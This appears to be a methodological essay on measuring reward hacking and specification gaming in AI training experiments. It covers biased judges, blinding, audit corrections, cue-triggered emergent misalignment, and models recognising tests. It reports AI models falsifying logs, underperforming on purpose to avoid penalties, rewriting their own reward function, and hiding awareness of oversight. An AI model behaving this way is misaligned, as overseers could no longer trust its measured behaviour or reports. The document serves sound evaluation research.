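Many hacks can't be detected with an exact check, so researchers use a language model as a judge. Suppose the models in both arms of an experiment game in 50% of their answers. The judge never flags an honest answer, but it detects 90% of the hacks in the control arm and only 60% in the treated arm. The measured hack rates are therefore 45% and 30%. The treatment only made hacks harder to detect, but it appears to have cut gaming by a third.

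This could easily happen if the treatment penalised hacks that a similar judge detects, because the hacks that remain after training would be the ones such judges miss.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, sets out the arithmetic. With everything expressed as a share of all answers in an arm:

**reported rate = true rate + false alarms − missed hacks**

In the example, the judge's net error is −5 points in the control arm and −20 in the treated arm, and the 15-point difference is the false effect. The judge's overall accuracy of 87.5% doesn't reveal the problem.

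A judge that is equally unreliable in both arms distorts the comparison less. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of a judge that catches 90% of true positives (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of true negatives (its specificity). Such a judge shrinks every difference to 85% of its true size, so a real effect of 20 points would appear as 17. It can't create an effect where there is none or reverse a real one.

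In a study of invented facts, Crayton found that an automatic scorer's error rate varied between prompts. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and then received various follow-up prompts. The scorer labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim. In a balanced sample of 288 replies, it did well on a standard accuracy measure (an F1 score of 0.916), but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 reply in 38) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 in 21) under another. These counts are small, and a formal test couldn't rule out chance.

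A comparison on matched cases is more convincing. With the automatic scorer, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral prompt on the same 300 cases. When a separate language model rated every reply, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher than this rater's (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). A second language model's ratings also gave a difference of 2.3 points, but nobody has compared either model's labels with those of people.

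### Blinding the graders

Graders who know which arm an answer came from may see what they expect. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* notes that randomisation doesn't prevent this bias, although the bias is unlikely to matter for an objective outcome such as death. Similarly, an exact check by a program needs no blinding.

Evidence from medical trials suggests that unblinded assessment causes considerable bias when outcomes require judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that trials with unblinded assessors exaggerated effects on subjective yes-or-no outcomes, with odds ratios about 36% more favourable on average (95% interval 4% to 57%). An analysis that combined subjective and objective outcomes found no such difference. *The impact of blinding on trial results* includes three studies that compared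 blinded and unblinded assessments within the same trials, and concludes that unblinded assessment probably overstates benefits. However, *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* found that the direction and size of the bias from a lack of blinding are unpredictable. Researchers therefore can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

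To blind the grading of a training experiment, someone outside the grading team can remove the arm labels and any training prompts, shuffle the answers from all arms and give every grader the same instructions. The instructions for a language-model judge should not mention the treatment or the hypothesis. To test the blinding, the graders can also guess which arm each answer came from. If they do much better than chance, the answers themselves reveal the treatment and the blinding has partly failed.

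Even a blinded judge can detect 90% of hacks in one arm and 60% in the other, because the answers differ between arms and its accuracy can differ with them. Su's judge, for example, favoured headings and bullet points even though it had no information about how the models had been trained.

### Auditing a random sample from each arm

To measure the judge's accuracy, people can grade a random sample of answers from each arm without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include answers that the judge labelled honest, since any hacks it missed will be among them. Checking only suspicious cases helps people find failures but not estimate how common they are. Under Crayton's neutral prompt, 66.7% of the scorer's positive labels were correct in a sample weighted towards difficult replies, compared with 95.8% in the balanced sample.

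Researchers can then correct the reported rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating sensitivity and specificity from human labels and applying a formula that originally served to correct medical screening tests:

**corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the invented example, this gives 45% ÷ 0.9 and 30% ÷ 0.6, which both equal 50%. But the correction has to use each arm's own figures. If the team used the judge's overall sensitivity of 75%, it would get 60% and 40%, and the false effect would grow from 15 percentage points to 20.

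*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real data. Two judges were much worse at grading one model's answers to biology questions than another's. In a comparison that applied the same correction to both models, the estimated difference in accuracy was negative with high confidence, even though the true difference was positive.

With a human audit of 200 answers per arm, the human labels alone would give a standard error of about 3.5 points for a true rate of 50%. Using the same audit to correct a judge's verdicts on a very large number of answers would reduce the standard error to about 1.7 points in the control arm. It would raise it to about 4.1 points in the treated arm, where the judge is poor, so reporting the human labels directly would be better there. Very small audits are little use for correction. Crayton had 48 labelled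 replies per prompt, and the interval for one corrected effect ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points.

These errors cover only the grading. The audit should also sample from every training run, because the model from one run may have learned a type of hack that the judge rarely catches.

### Behaviour that needs a trigger

Even perfect grading covers only what the model does during the test. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) showed that several common treatments can leave bad behaviour in place but confine it to prompts that resemble the training data. The paper studied the emergent misalignment that training on insecure code can cause, so its results are not direct evidence about specification gaming.

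The team fine-tuned OpenAI models on harmful data and tried to prevent or remove the resulting misalignment. They then asked the models open questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without cues from the training data. For models trained on insecure code, one cue was a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
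|---|---|---|---|
| 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

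The mixtures of code and chat provide the clearest evidence, with at least three seeds for each mixture. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the models seemed almost entirely aligned without the cue. The result for later training on harmless chats is much weaker. That training removed nearly all of the measured misalignment, leaving about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 (0.41%) when three models each answered eight questions 100 times.

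The teaching experiment compared seven models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose with seven control models trained on secure code. Only the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers when the test questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, so that cue alone didn't produce them. The effect almost disappeared in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

#### Triggers left by inoculation

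Training with inoculation prompts also left triggers in models, which fits the evidence that such prompts can tie a behaviour to a context. In one experiment, every training example carried a system prompt describing a malicious, evil assistant. At test time, the eight inoculated models gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as one asking for a truth-seeking AI, while the original model and models trained on secure code did not. These answers are stronger evidence of a trigger than misaligned answers under the original inoculation prompt, because a model told to be evil may only be following instructions.

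In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used the formatting from those examples. Inoculation, which meant training with a prompt to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, usually removed this behaviour. Restoring the prompt at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the behaviour. The analysis excludes one of the ten models because inoculation failed on it. This is reasonable for studying behaviour that remains hidden when inoculation appears to work, but it means the results don't measure how well inoculation works on average.

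GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers. Under the exact inoculation prompt, it then gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if the training answers came from another model, and 11.6% if they were its own. After training on its own answers, it gave no misaligned answers under similar harmless prompts. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on full reasoning was associated with less misalignment than training on answers alone. RL also trains a model on its own answers, often with reasoning, so prompts may trigger misalignment less strongly after RL than they did in these experiments. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test RL, but they cite an Anthropic experiment on models that had learned to reward hack during RL. In that experiment, later safety training removed misalignment on chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some agentic tasks.

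#### Testing with and without the cue

To find out whether a treatment removes gaming or confines it, researchers can test every arm with and without features of the training context. In an invented example, the results might be:

| | Hack rate without training cues | Hack rate with training cues |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 40% | 45% |
| Treated | 5% | 42% |

The treatment lowers gaming by 35 points on ordinary tests but by only 3 when the cues are present. The control arm also needs to be tested with the cues, because they may encourage gaming in any model.

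Cues for a coding experiment could include a phrase from the training prompt, the name of the test function or the layout of the files. The overwrite-tests study renamed the function at test time. That was sensible for its question, but a study of whether hacking remains after a countermeasure would need the original name too. Instructions with the opposite meaning can also act as triggers, so the test set should include some. The researchers should choose all the cues in advance.

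Researchers who ran the training know what the data contained. An outside tester often doesn't, and may never guess the right cue.

### When a model recognises the test

A treatment can also lower the measured hack rate by making the model better at recognising tests. Suppose a model games in 5% of tasks that it recognises as tests and 40% of tasks that it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of the tests, its measured rate is 33%. If training raises recognition to 80%, the measured rate falls to 12%, even though the model would still game in 40% of real tasks if it mistook none of them for tests.

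In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI described how metagaming grew during RL. They use the term for reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that are not part of the task's scenario. Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness, because a model can reason that a monitor will catch it without deciding whether it is being tested.

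Researchers followed OpenAI's o3 through a period of RL meant to build capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model stated that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in general increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, since metagaming rose even on a test where the amount of reasoning hardly changed.

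The researchers also compared the late RL checkpoint with the released model:

| Test | Metagaming, late RL checkpoint | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs under pressure | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid a penalty for high scores | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given |

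The fall in log falsification may mean that the later training succeeded, or that the model learned to recognise what the test rewards without writing this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell these explanations apart. The other two rows show that the later training did not reduce metagaming everywhere.

#### Why spoken awareness is a lower bound

Counts of test awareness in a model's written reasoning give a minimum, provided the flagged passages really show awareness. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that developers also withhold or summarise much of their models' reasoning, so outside researchers never see some of it.

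Unfamiliar vocabulary makes references to oversight harder to find. In the o3 run, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to oversight outside the task, which the researchers noticed only through extensive manual review. A search for words like "test" and "evaluation" would have missed them.

Discarding the answers that mention a test leaves in those where the model suspected a test but didn't say so. It also selects answers by something the treatment may have changed, as does dropping the runs in which the model never found a loophole.

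A better method is to vary the signs of a test by giving the finished model from every arm the same tasks in two forms, one obviously artificial and one copied from real use. If the treatment reduces gaming only in the artificial form, a likely explanation is that the model recognises the test. Telling the model that nobody is watching is a weaker method, because the statement may itself look like part of a test. Researchers can avoid putting that statement in the prompt by using documents to change the model's beliefs before the test.

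Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found high rates of metagaming alongside misaligned actions. A model may also conclude that a test rewards the exploit. Recognising the test can therefore make a treatment look better or worse than it is.

### From constructed tests to deployed systems

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) examined how far published experiments support claims about real systems. It covered 19 studies of eight properties, including reward hacking, that might help an AI system escape human control. Three raters assessed whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure (construct validity), covered the main aspects of that property (content validity), and had results that were likely to hold elsewhere (external validity).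 They rated each type of validity as reasonable, in need of caution or insufficient.

Only two of the studies concerned reward hacking. The study by Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), which tested reasoning models on chess, was rated "reasonable" for construct validity and "caution" for the other two criteria. The study by Denison and colleagues (2024) was rated "caution" for all three. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of increasingly easy-to-game tasks, after which the models sometimes rewrote their own reward function. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but it persisted after training meant to remove it.

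The assessment calls the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The ratings are also somewhat uncertain because the raters did not always agree. One of the three raters judged the chess study's construct validity insufficient, and one judged its external validity insufficient. Across all the studies, the raters were unanimous on 60% of the scores.

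None of the 19 studies received a "reasonable" rating for external validity. For reward hacking, the main doubt raised in the assessment is whether the behaviour would appear without special prompts or a specially designed series of training tasks. But the assessment covers models only up to mid-2025, and the later tests of released models provide more evidence that gaming occurs on ordinary-looking tasks. The assessment is also about whether models show a property, not whether a particular treatment causes it. In a causal experiment, the difference between the arms must also carry over to real use, not just the hack rate in one of them.

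How much a treatment changes the overall rate of hacking on real tasks depends partly on how often those tasks contain a usable loophole. If a treatment lowers hacking by 79 percentage points on tasks with a usable loophole, and only 1% of real tasks have one, it would lower the overall rate by less than one percentage point. The effect could also be larger or smaller on loopholes that differ from the one planted in the experiment.

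Uuk and colleagues recommend more realistic tests, monitoring after release and independent evaluators. They warn that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically. Much specification gaming is easier to study, however. A team could give the finished models from both arms the same random sample of real coding tasks in an isolated environment, then have blinded programmers check the results for hacks.
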